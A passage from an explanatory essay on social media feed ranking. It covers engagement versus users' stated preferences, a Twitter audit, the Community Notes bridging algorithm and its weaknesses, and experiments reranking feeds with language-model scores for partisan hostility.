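Two of these changes lengthen the session from two items to five. One of them more than doubles the user's benefit and the other removes most of it, but the platform can't distinguish them by session length. If it keeps making the content more moreish, sessions grow to six items at p = 0.8, where the benefit reaches zero. Beyond that point the user quits entirely, so the platform would see its figures improve steadily until the user suddenly left. This can happen even to a company that cares only about its users' welfare, because the mistake is in how it interprets their behavior.

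Engagement can also mislead when people aren't scrolling impulsively. For example, they may watch a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have served them better. But Kleinberg and colleagues prove that ranking by engagement gives nearly the best result for users if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. They propose several ways for a platform to check how closely it meets these conditions. It can ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths, or check whether sessions are getting longer while fewer people visit. It can also suggest a break during a session. If many users leave at that point, they were probably staying on impulse.

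The paper has no platform data. It treats people leaving as a warning sign that the app has stopped being worth it, but this depends on users knowing how their visits will go. Someone who always expects to stay for five minutes but stays for an hour may never quit.

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, look at when people come back. These four Meta researchers assume that each session makes another visit more likely in two ways. It leaves an impulsive pull that fades quickly and, if it was useful, a reason to return that fades slowly. If s is the time since a past session, then:

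rate of visits = μ + Σ [a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

Here μ is the user's ordinary rate of visits, and Σ adds up the effects of all past sessions. The impulsive and useful effects have sizes a₁ and a₂, which depend on what the session contained, and they fade at rates β₁ and β₂. The team's simulations mostly used rates of 4 and 1. At those rates, the impulsive effect drops to about 2% of its initial strength after one unit of time and the useful effect drops to 37%, so later visits mostly reflect usefulness. Because sessions contain different items, the model can learn which items produce the lasting effect and rank by that.

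The team proved that the two effects can be separated with enough data if they fade at different speeds. In simulations, the errors became very large when the speeds were equal. Ranking by estimated usefulness gave simulated users the highest benefit possible, while ranking by engagement gave them about half as much, even when impulse and usefulness conflicted only slightly. But these users behaved exactly as the model assumes. Agarwal and colleagues leave out long-term addictive behavior, and the model would treat a person who opens an app every morning from habit as someone who finds it useful. The proof also requires that a session's content not depend on when the user visited before, whereas real feeds adapt to past visits.

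### 806 people rate their own timelines

All three models assume that what people do can differ from what they want. Smitha Milli, who had worked on the anchor model, later led an audit that measured this difference on Twitter. In February 2023, the team recruited 806 American users through an online platform for paid tasks. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, while covering the page so that the person couldn't read them. The team also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts the person followed.

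Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each one, they answered yes, no or indifferent to whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it when they use Twitter. They also judged the author's emotions and their own. If they considered a tweet political, they said how far it leaned left or right, whether it expressed hostility toward the other political side, and how it made them feel about each side.

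The tweets chosen by the engagement ranking were more partisan and more hostile to the other side than the chronological tweets, by 0.24 standard deviations (SD) each. They also expressed more anger, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. Readers felt worse about the other side after reading them (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD). They also felt happier, angrier, sadder and more anxious. The team had predicted more happiness but less of the other three emotions, since a company wants users to return. Labels from the language model GPT-4 gave similar results for the tweets' content.

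Participants wanted the engagement-ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 SD, but they wanted the engagement-ranked political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. The audit therefore shows a modest conflict between engagement ranking and what users want, mainly over political tweets.

The chronological timeline is an imperfect baseline, because people often follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. The audit also recorded reactions to single tweets, which may not lead to lasting change. Milli and colleagues point to a 2023 study that followed Facebook and Instagram users for up to three months and found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other.

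### A timeline built from the answers

The team then simulated a feed that follows stated preferences. For each person, it scored the roughly 20 tweets they had rated as 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This analysis was exploratory, unlike the main comparison, which the team had registered in advance.

The resulting timeline was happier and less angry, sad and anxious than the engagement timeline. It was also less partisan and contained less hostility between the political sides, but nearly all of that improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the two timelines.

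Race and religion may work differently from political party. The audit cites a 2023 study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which engagement ranking showed people more content from their own racial or religious group and ranking by stated preference showed them less. One explanation is that people favor their own race or religion mostly by reflex and their own party partly on purpose.

The simulation had very few tweets to choose from. The engagement ranking had selected about half of them, and there may have been few civil tweets from the other side. A platform could search a far larger pool, but it would have to predict the answers, whereas the simulation used the real ones.

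Milli and colleagues also tested a variant that breaks ties differently. If someone says yes to 14 of their 20 tweets, four of those must be dropped. The original version drops four at random, while the variant drops the ones that express hostility toward the other side. The variant greatly reduced such hostility compared with both of Twitter's timelines, without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. Each reader's total score on the survey question stays the same because the reader rated the tied tweets equally.

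The answers had only three levels, which produces many ties. A finer scale would produce fewer, and a platform would have to overrule some small preferences to get the same result. That may still make little difference to users. Northwestern University (2026) reported a two-month experiment in which a feed that demoted very frequent posters and probably toxic posts reduced exposure to toxic content while preserving enjoyment.

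### Should answers outrank behavior?

Economists have traditionally trusted behavior more than survey answers. People give up nothing by answering a survey, and their answers may not predict what they will do, whereas watching something for an hour takes an hour of their time. Someone can say in a survey that they want long reports on housing policy and then skip them all, and a feed based on their answers would be worse for them.

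The argument for relying on users' answers is that their behavior on a feed reflects quick reactions, whereas the audit's participants said directly what they wanted to see. Twitter users spent more time on the engagement-ranked feed, but the audit's participants liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed.

As a group, the participants neither welcomed opposing views nor rejected insults aimed at the other party. Someone trying to impress a researcher would probably have done both. This gives some reason to doubt that the participants wanted to look respectable, as a skeptic could object because they were paid.

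Kleinberg and colleagues can't settle the dispute, because they assume that the user's actual preferences are those of the reflective self. Someone who thinks that wanting to watch silly videos all evening is as legitimate as planning to read more could accept all of their mathematics and still reject that assumption.

Newer evidence suggests that some kinds of behavior reveal users' values better than others. Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 American X users about their basic values, such as tradition, security and caring, and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds in autumn 2024. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their stated values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the "For You" ranking amplified had a slight negative correlation with users' stated values (−0.15). This negative correlation was clear for Democrats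 (−0.23) and close to zero for Republicans (−0.04).

Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the party and the action. Replies hardly matched them, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The team suggests that users argue with posts they dislike and that the ranking then shows them more such posts. It has not tested this causal explanation, and its behavioral data cover only 961 actions by 149 people. A reply to an opponent also doesn't prove that the user regrets seeing the post. Still, these figures are a reason to doubt the value of 0.93 that the anchor model gave to replies.

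Following an account, reposting and pressing "See less often" are behaviors that come close to stating what a person wants. Lingering on a post and replying in anger are much further from such statements. The evidence supports giving deliberate signals, including survey answers, more weight than reactive ones when the two conflict, especially for political content, but it does not support ignoring behavior. If people received a feed built from their survey answers and freely chose to go back to the old one a few months later, that would be a good reason to doubt the answers.

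People can still favor hostile tweets when they answer a survey deliberately. A reader who asks for more tweets mocking the other party has stated a real preference, as did YouTube viewers who said they were satisfied with false videos. But the people mocked in those tweets were not surveyed. A platform that breaks ties against such tweets is therefore acting on its own value.

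## Community Notes: rewarding agreement across opposing groups

A feed built from one person's answers ignores the views of the people its posts attack. Bridging takes those views into account by favoring items that people from opposing groups approve of. The best-known system of this kind is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write short notes adding context to posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate the notes, and X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful.

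Community Notes selects notes rather than ordering a feed. But among acceptable notes, it gives higher scores to those that appeal to people on opposing sides of a divide, and a platform could score posts in a similar way.

### How the score works

Twitter started the program in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. An early version recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", a bar that one side could clear alone if it supplied most of the raters. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement, which predicts each rating as a sum:

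predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The term μ is the overall mean, and iᵤ is the rater's general leniency. The terms fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on an axis of disagreement. If both are on the same side, their product is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. The note term, iₙ, is the helpfulness that remains after the model accounts for leniency and sides, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

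The model finds the positions that best reproduce past ratings, without any labels for who is on which side. Meta's *Community Notes*, a page about the company's own version, gives the example of three people who watch the same sports videos. Alex and Harshita rate five notes about football helpful, while Maria rates all five unhelpful. If all three later like the same note, the informative part is that Maria agrees with the other two.

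The model minimizes its squared errors plus a penalty on large terms. The penalty is five times as heavy on μ, iᵤ and iₙ (0.15) as on the positions (0.03), so the model explains ratings by people's sides as far as it can before it gives a note a high iₙ, which represents broad appeal. In 2022, a note needed an iₙ of at least 0.40 to be rated helpful. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the same formula and threshold are still at the core of the system, and a note's position must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

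### Two notes with the same average

Suppose eight people rate two notes. Six raters are at −1 on the axis and two are at +1. All are equally lenient (iᵤ = 0), μ is 0.2, and for now there are no penalties.

| | Six raters at −1 | Two raters at +1 | Average rating | Position fₙ | Note term iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | All "helpful" | Both "not helpful" | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.30 |
| Note B | Three "helpful", three "somewhat" | One "helpful", one "somewhat" | 0.75 | 0 | 0.55 |

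For Note A, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger group and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller one, which matches the ratings. The two notes have equal averages, but only Note B passes 0.40.

A note's ratings can be plotted against the raters' positions, with a straight line drawn through the points. The line's slope is the note's position, and its height at the middle of the horizontal axis, minus 0.2, is the note term. More raters at −1 would raise Note A's average rating but not the line's height at the middle.

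If the raters are evenly split between the two sides, the note term does no better than an average. With four raters on each side, a note that one side calls helpful and the other unhelpful has a term of 0.3, and so does a note that all eight call somewhat helpful. The separate limit on position is needed to tell them apart. The two sides don't need to be equally keen for a note to pass. A note that one side calls helpful and the other somewhat helpful passes, with a term of 0.55 and a position 0.25 from the center.

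The penalties make it harder for a note with few ratings to pass, so passing depends on how many people have rated the note as well as how much they agree. Laprevotte calculates that the penalties currently have the same effect as about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. If Note B's raters came equally from both sides, its term would be only 0.26 after eight ratings and would reach 0.40 after 24.

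A single axis fits some subjects badly, so X also trains separate models for certain topics, according to its *Guide update for Topic Models* (2024). It sorts posts into topics partly by seed words such as "Messi" and "Ronaldo". At first, these models could only block a note, which they did if the note's term for the topic was below 0.25 or its position was beyond 0.5. X's *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025) describes a higher threshold for notes that surprisingly many raters mark as incorrect. Since late 2025, X has also used another model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

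### The Birdwatch evaluation

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the notes on Twitter users who were not in the program. Some saw a potentially misleading tweet alone, and others saw it with a note. Both groups then said whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim.

In a December 2021 survey of 7,387 people, those who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with the claim, while those who saw notes chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely. In an April 2022 survey of 15,935 people, which used new notes, the reduction for the new method was 26%. The April figure is the safer estimate because Twitter had used the December survey to choose among several algorithms, and the best result in such a comparison is usually due partly to luck. However, the April survey also included notes that scored somewhat too low for publication, which may have weakened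 the effect. Only the December survey compared the new method with the 84% rule.

Republicans found the bridging notes more helpful than notes from the simpler methods by about 10 percentage points, and Democrats by about three, but the effect did not differ significantly between the parties. Even so, nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans called the selected notes helpful in April.

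In a separate experiment on Twitter itself, people who saw notes on posts were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet them. In the surveys, notes had no significant effect when Twitter asked whether a tweet was "accurate" instead of whether people agreed with its claim. The team suspects that some readers accept the correction but still feel that the tweet expresses a larger truth.

### Accurate, late and rarely shown

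The published notes seem to be mostly accurate on COVID-19 vaccines, the subject researchers have checked most directly. Laprevotte cites a 2024 study in which medical professionals judged 98% of these notes to be accurate. This is strong evidence that notes about vaccines are reliable, but many claims about politics are harder to check than claims about medicine.

X published only 10.7% of the 857,256 notes in Laprevotte's data, which covers notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share had been broadly declining since May 2024. *Community Notes* (2025) compared languages and found that 24.3% of Serbian notes became "helpful" but only 5.8% of Polish ones. Of 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no "helpful" notes.

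A published note can still disappear, because X keeps updating a note's status for two weeks. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that, in data from November 2022 to July 2024, 30.2% of the notes X displayed later disappeared.

Notes also arrive late. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that notes that reached "helpful" status took an average of 21.7 hours to do so after they were written. The median was 6.2 hours, so a minority of very slow notes pulls the average up. The wait for someone to write a note adds to the delay, and *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that the median wait for a first note on health posts was 10.4 hours.

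The delay before a good note appears greatly reduces its effect. Laprevotte cites studies that found notes cut reshares of misleading posts by 45% to 62%, but typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. If a note affects only the last fifth of the reshares, it lowers the total by about 9% to 12%.

Part of the problem is a lack of raters. Laprevotte looked at notes that met X's other core conditions but scored below 0.40, and found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Many would never get more, since 44% of the older notes in this group received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

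Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its evidence is at least as strong, on eight measures, as that of five notes X has already published. The measures include support and opposition on each side. In a replay of past data, the rule added 35,945 notes, and randomly sampled raters found them helpful about as often as the notes that only X's system had published (86% and 87% of ratings). When both systems published a note, the rule did so a median of 0.9 hours sooner. A replay can't be used to tell how people would have rated the notes if they had appeared earlier.

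### Other platforms

In 2025, Meta ended its professional fact-checking program in the United States and adopted a version of X's open-source algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. YouTube and TikTok have tried similar features. Mündges (2026) reports in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that by September 2026, Meta had more than 1.4 million contributors and 50,000 notes, and was starting tests in sixteen Latin American countries. More than 200 million Americans saw a note in July 2026. These totals don't measure how many misleading posts went without a note.

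Comparisons with professional fact-checkers suggest that most false posts get no note. Notes on Instagram covered 3% of the posts that one fact-checking site had debunked, according to *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026). Before the US midterm elections, the ratings company NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false election claims it examined on X, according to *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026).

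These figures measure the whole program, so we can't attribute all of the gap to bridging. A post may lack a note because nobody wrote one, because too few people rated it, or because the raters disagreed. X has let AI systems write notes since July 2025 to increase the supply, and eight bots write half of all notes, according to a headline in Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*. People still do the rating, so more notes also mean more competition for raters.

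### From notes to feeds

Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, argue for applying the idea much more widely. They define bridging systems as ones that increase mutual understanding and trust across divides and make room for productive conflict. These include social media feeds, facilitated meetings, and "collective response systems", which gather opinions from large groups. One collective response system, Polis, sorts participants into opinion groups and highlights statements that all the groups tend to support. Ovadya and Thorburn treat all bridging systems as ways of allocating attention, because a facilitator who invites a quiet participant to speak and a feed that moves a post up both determine what people see or hear next.

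Under this definition, the goal is understanding and trust, and approval from both sides is only a proxy. Both sides can approve of something without coming to understand or trust each other more, for instance when they enjoy a joke about a third group.

An internal Facebook study of comment ranking in 2020 provides the most relevant early evidence from a feed product. Cunningham and colleagues report that comments that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be of "much higher quality" than comments that drew it from a politically uniform audience. People engaged less with bullying comments, and the language was more "affiliative, helpful, and respectful". Participants from several other platforms at the 2023 workshop had also built measures of audience diversity, and they generally thought these correlated with quality.

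The public summary gives no effect sizes, and the signs of quality concern civility, not truth. A post that starts a fight between the parties also draws replies from both, so a bridging score for a feed should use actions that express approval, such as likes.

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, looks at a comment's language rather than its audience. Its Perspective service began by detecting toxic comments and later added experimental classifiers for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Compassion means expressing concern or support for others, curiosity means trying to understand another person or idea better, and reasoning means making specific, well-argued points without provocation. The classifiers learn from human raters' labels. Matching those labels on new comments shows only that the classifiers can detect text that sounds curious, for example, and testing whether such text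 improves relations between opposing groups requires a different experiment.

A post can score well on language and badly on approval, or the reverse. "I'm honestly curious why nobody will discuss the missing ballots" sounds like a question, but it may infuriate supporters of the winning candidate. A blunt complaint about airline fees may please both parties but express no compassion.

The approaches also have different practical weaknesses. A language classifier can score a post before anyone has seen it, while an approval score requires reactions or predictions of them. But writers can learn to sound curious without listening to anyone, and a classifier may give low scores to posts by people who are justifiably angry. Facebook's result suggests that approval and respectful language often go together, so a platform could score new posts by their language, then by approval once people have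 reacted. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge later tried feeds based on both.

### A true claim that one side rejects

A correct note about an election result might get an average rating of 0.9 from raters on one side and 0.1 from those on the other. With μ at 0.2 and the two sides at −1 and +1, its note term is 0.3, which is too low for X to show it. A false note with the same ratings would get the same score, because the formula has no input for truth.

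Wojcik and colleagues acknowledged that in an extreme case the system might work well only on trivial topics, but said that in practice they had seen good notes on contentious political and health questions. Contributors can propose several notes on one post, and the algorithm can pick the least polarizing of equally good ones. Keith Coleman, who leads the program, said in Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes* that COVID was a good test because the team wanted notes that even people who normally disagree would find helpful.

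Better wording helps when readers object to a note's tone, but not much when they dispute its facts. The designers chose to accept more missing notes in return for fewer bad ones, which is reasonable for a label that everyone sees. As a result, a false post stays uncorrected for as long as one side defends it. As with YouTube's satisfaction surveys, the remedy is a separate measure of accuracy, such as professional fact-checks.

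### A minority's grievance

The axis reflects whichever disagreement best explains the ratings, and large groups produce most of the ratings. In the 2022 data, adding a second axis reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073, so the team kept one. That is sensible for prediction, but the omitted axes may capture a small group's conflicts.

Suppose that disabled passengers, who make up 3% of a platform's users, post about how a bus company treats them. If most people on both the left and the right find the posts tiresome, a score based on agreement between those two groups will rank the posts low, and the disabled passengers will be ignored.

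Ovadya and Thorburn's definition leaves room for a reply, because it requires productive conflict across divides but does not limit these to divides between political parties. A platform could measure approval separately among disabled passengers and other passengers and give the two equal weight. But someone would have to choose the groups and work out who belongs to them, whereas Community Notes can infer its axis from ratings alone. Ranking by engagement does not protect disabled passengers either, since a post that few people click on also ranks low.

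### A bland post that everyone accepts

In Community Notes, a bland note has little to gain, because it has to add something to a particular post. A feed has no such restriction. In this invented example, a platform scores each post by its approval rate on the side that likes it less:

| Post | Left approves | Right approves | Lower of the two | Typical for the topic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
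| Photo of a sunset | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Argument about rent control | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | +0.20 |
| Insult aimed at the right | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

Ranking by the lower approval rate puts the sunset first, but comparing each post with what is typical for its topic puts the argument about rent control first. The second method fits an earlier definition by Ovadya, which Wojcik and colleagues quote, of rewarding behavior that leads to positive interactions "even when the topic may be divisive". But the correction depends on how the platform defines its topics, and a mild post on a bitter subject could still rank above a more important one.

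A ranking formula can also combine bridging with other terms, such as engagement, so that dull posts that offend nobody would not automatically fill the feed.

### Coordinated raters

A group can try to hide a note by voting against it. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a claim an account called Shadow of Ezra had posted about Jacqueline Kennedy and drug use. The note reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. Journalists at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by this account and one other. The timing is suspicious, though many notes lose their status without any known campaign.

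Attackers can also fake agreement by building up rating histories that place their accounts on opposite sides, then having both sets of accounts approve the same note. Using historical data, *Gaming Consensus* (2026) found that fewer than ten ratings could push up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold. In some cases, a "not helpful" rating even raised a note's score. This can happen because a low rating from far out on one side can tilt the fitted line and raise it in the middle.

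The researchers tested the core formula without all of X's other defenses and have since added countermeasures to the live system. X also gives more weight to raters with a record of identifying notes that people from different sides find helpful, according to its *Contributor scores*. This makes new fake accounts less useful but gives honest raters a reason to vote for the likely winner.

Making notes easier to publish can make some attacks easier. In Laprevotte's simulations, adding the proposed rule to X's rules raised the share of targeted notes that five coordinated accounts could get published from 4.0% to 17.7%, but lowered the share that one established account could suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%. Bridging is still harder to game than a simple majority vote, because attackers need support that appears to come from both sides. They would have more reason to try in a feed, where a high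 rank can be worth money or votes.

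## X and YouTube: language models that rank by written criteria

Like Jigsaw's classifiers, a large language model can rate a post before anyone has reacted to it. But it works from a written description of the quality to be rated, so it doesn't need human labels for each new quality.

Researchers have used language models to rank posts and videos by written criteria in two ways. One group had a model score posts one at a time for hostility to democracy and to political opponents, then used the scores to reorder people's feeds on X. Another group gave models whole lists of YouTube recommendations and told them how to order the videos.

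### Why make a societal value the target?

*Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, 2023) argues that every feed already promotes some values. Most promote individual values, such as personal agency, enjoyment and stimulation. When this harms society, platforms add a fix for the particular problem, such as a survey to catch clickbait or a team to remove gore.

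Bernstein and colleagues consider these fixes too indirect. Reducing misinformation meets only a small part of what a thriving democracy needs, and moderators mostly act on posts bad enough to remove. The group wants platforms to name a societal value, measure it in each post, and give that measure a weight in the ranking.

There is some evidence for the argument's assumption that a feed built around individual experience has harmful social effects. In the two-month experiment that Northwestern University reported, the engagement-based feed amplified moral outrage and political content the most. Compared with a chronological feed, it increased them by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it.

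Bernstein and colleagues think direct measurement has become possible because social scientists have spent decades writing questionnaires and rating guides that different people can apply consistently. Instructions that precise can also guide a language model. Their method has four steps:

1. Find a construct that social scientists have already defined and tested.
2. Turn it into instructions for a model.
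3. Check the model's ratings against those of trained people.
4. Put the ratings into the ranking.

Bernstein and colleagues accept that promoting one value can damage another. In their account, Facebook's ranking for "meaningful social interactions" increased the spread of misinformation. Ranking by engagement can help marginalized groups find one another, but it also makes them easier to harass. Bernstein and colleagues leave these conflicts unresolved, but ask platforms to measure what each change promotes and undermines. They also suggest that a platform could offer a "prodemocratic feed" to users who want one.

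There is a good case that platforms can't avoid choosing values. But a set of instructions may not measure the value it is named after, so each set needs checking.

### Eight components and one invented post

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2024) carried out the four steps in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*. They use "societal objective function" to mean a ranking target built from a social-science construct. Their construct, anti-democratic attitudes, comes from a study in which Voelkel and colleagues tested 25 interventions on about 32,000 people. The construct has eight components, including partisan animosity, or dislike of people in the opposing party.

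The original questionnaire measures people's attitudes. Jia and colleagues needed to rate posts, so they asked how far a post would promote each attitude in its readers. They wrote a rule for rating each of the eight attitudes from 1 (absent) to 3 (strong), then added up the ratings. The total runs from 8 to 24, and the feed shows the posts with the lowest totals first.

The table applies the rules to an invented post: "The crooked Greens are DESTROYING this country! Our senators must refuse to sit down with them over the water bill."

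| Component | What counts in this post | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Insult to a party, exaggeration | 3 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | No such support, but insult and exaggeration | 2 |
| Support for partisan violence | No such support, but insult and exaggeration | 2 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | No such support | 1 |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | Insult, exaggeration | 3 |
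| Social distrust (of people in general) | Insult, exaggeration | 3 |
| Social distance (avoiding opposing partisans) | Words that increase distrust, exaggeration | 2 |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | One-sided stance, exaggeration | 3 |
| Total | | 19 |

The rules don't cover two of these cases, so the table uses the nearest rating. For undemocratic candidates, they give no rating to a post that contains insults but supports no such candidate. For social distance, they give no rating to a post that is emotional but doesn't mention an event that damages communities, such as a mass shooting.

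A calmer writer might post, "Our senators should not negotiate with the Greens over the water bill." This still opposes cooperation between the parties. But the rule for opposition to bipartisanship covers only insults, words that reduce trust, and emotion or exaggeration, so the post scores 1 on that component and about 9 in total.

The rules also have no rating for a post that supports an undemocratic practice without insults or emotion. A polite proposal to close polling stations in Green districts clearly supports such a practice, but a post needs insults and emotion as well to get a 3.

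The total therefore largely measures tone. Emotion or exaggeration appears in all eight rules, and the rules for social distrust and opposition to bipartisanship list exactly the same factors. Insulting posts and anti-democratic posts probably overlap a good deal, but this score would do little about a politician who calmly proposes to ignore an election result. Bernstein and colleagues gave a general warning about this danger, writing that "we are damned to mean what we say" if designers can't put what they mean into an objective.

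### Three studies with a mock feed

Jia and colleagues first tested the idea without a language model, by having two team members rate 405 public political Facebook posts by hand. The raters' totals agreed closely, at 0.895 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In March 2023, 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans took part in the first study. Most read 60 political posts in one of six feeds, while one group saw no feed. Participants then rated their feelings toward the opposing party. The table shows the average animosity on a scale where 100 is the coldest.

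| Feed | Animosity toward the other party |
|---|---|
| No feed | 70.1 |
| Anti-democratic posts at the bottom | 73.3 |
| Chronological | 73.6 |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced | 74.4 |
| Anti-democratic posts behind a warning | 75.0 |
| Alternating liberal and conservative sources | 77.5 |
| Ranked by engagement | 78.7 |

Moving anti-democratic posts to the bottom reduced animosity by about 0.25 standard deviations compared with ranking by engagement. A chronological feed did about as well, and people who saw no feed had the lowest animosity. The new ranking seems to have prevented some of the animosity that an engagement-ranked political feed produces, without making readers warmer than they would have been with no feed.

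Warnings worked poorly, especially for Republicans. Readers of the feed with warnings were much more likely than others to think the platform threatened free speech. The feeds that moved or replaced posts did not raise this concern.

The study found an effect on dislike of the other party, but no feed changed support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election. These are the attitudes that threaten democracy most directly, and Jia and colleagues note that earlier research also found them harder to change with short interventions.

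In the second study, GPT-4 rated posts by the same written rules. On 200 posts set aside for testing, its totals had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human totals and were off by 1.2 points on average. Agreement was high on partisan animosity (0.81) but slightly worse than chance on support for undemocratic practices (−0.09).

The human raters had given 99% of the test posts a 1 for undemocratic practices, so there was little variation for GPT-4 to match. The rule's wording may have added to the problem, because it gives a 2 to any insulting post, even one that supports no undemocratic practice. A model that applies it literally will often disagree with people who almost always chose 1. Because this component hardly varied, it had little influence on the ranking, and the good correlation for the total score hides GPT-4's failure to match the raters on it.

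The third study repeated the experiment in June 2023 with 558 new participants. Average animosity was 74.8 with the engagement ranking, 69.0 with the human scores and 69.3 with GPT-4's scores. Ranking by GPT-4's scores thus reduced animosity by 0.25 standard deviations, about as much as ranking by the human scores. Participants spent about the same amount of time on each feed.

In both experiments, the statistically clear effects were among weak partisans. Jia and colleagues had not planned this comparison. In the third study, GPT-4's ranking had a larger effect on weak partisans (0.26) than on strong ones (0.14), but neither effect was statistically significant on its own.

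The mock feed contained only political posts. Jia and colleagues expected a smaller effect in real use, citing estimates that political posts make up about 6% of what people see on Twitter and 2% on Facebook.

### Ten days on X

Several of the same researchers then tested the method on people's own feeds. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) report a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They did not need X's cooperation because participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the "For You" feed, sent it to the team's server and displayed it in a new order.

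In the 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, a language model first picked out the political posts, then counted how many of the eight components each one expressed. Posts with four or more counted as hostile. In the first three days, when the extension changed nothing, hostile posts made up 10.6% of the posts people viewed.

For the next seven days, the team ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the extension moved hostile posts so far down that people had to scroll through several loads of the feed to reach them. In the other, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, chosen to match the participant's politics.

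The extension sometimes added a short survey to the feed, and participants completed a longer one the day after the experiment. All ratings below are on scales from 0 to 100, and changes are relative to the control group.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth toward the other party, next day | +2.11 | −2.48 |
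| Warmth toward the other party, in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The two next-day changes in warmth are only just statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. The result is more convincing because the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions and surveys in the feed showed the same pattern. Piccardi and colleagues detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans.

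Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The changes in anger and sadness did not appear in the next day's survey, and neither experiment affected how calm or excited people felt.

The two experiments changed exposure by very different amounts, but removing almost all hostile posts from view changed next-day warmth by about as much as adding 23% more. The added posts always took the participant's side, which may help explain the similarity, or the similarity may be chance, since the estimates are imprecise. Either way, a platform can't assume that feelings change in proportion to exposure.

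Piccardi and colleagues compare the effect to about three years' growth in hostility between American partisans. The comparison conveys the effect's size, but a trend that builds over three years is probably more durable than a change measured the day after a week-long experiment. In a press release about the paper, *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, Beckwith writes that it remains unknown whether the effects persist. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge later tested other rankings for six months on several platforms.

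The 2023 research found no such effect on Facebook and Instagram, possibly because it switched people to a chronological feed, which changes everything a little. This experiment changed only the posts most likely to cause hostility. The platform may matter too. In a commentary that Beckwith quotes, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker write that "What is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok".

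### Did people use X less?

The preprint reported no significant effect on time spent, visits, likes or reposts, but accounts of the version published in *Science* report some declines. According to ScienceBlog, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, though they reacted to a slightly higher share of what they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports less time and fewer likes.

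The published version is more reliable, and it suggests that lowering hostility has a small commercial cost, at least in the first week. The effect could be different after several months, as with YouTube's tabloid-style videos.

In an exploratory analysis in the preprint, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than milder ones. A platform might therefore lose less engagement by replacing hostile political posts with milder political ones than with nonpolitical ones, though the experiment did not test this.

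### Does lowering hostility promote a value?

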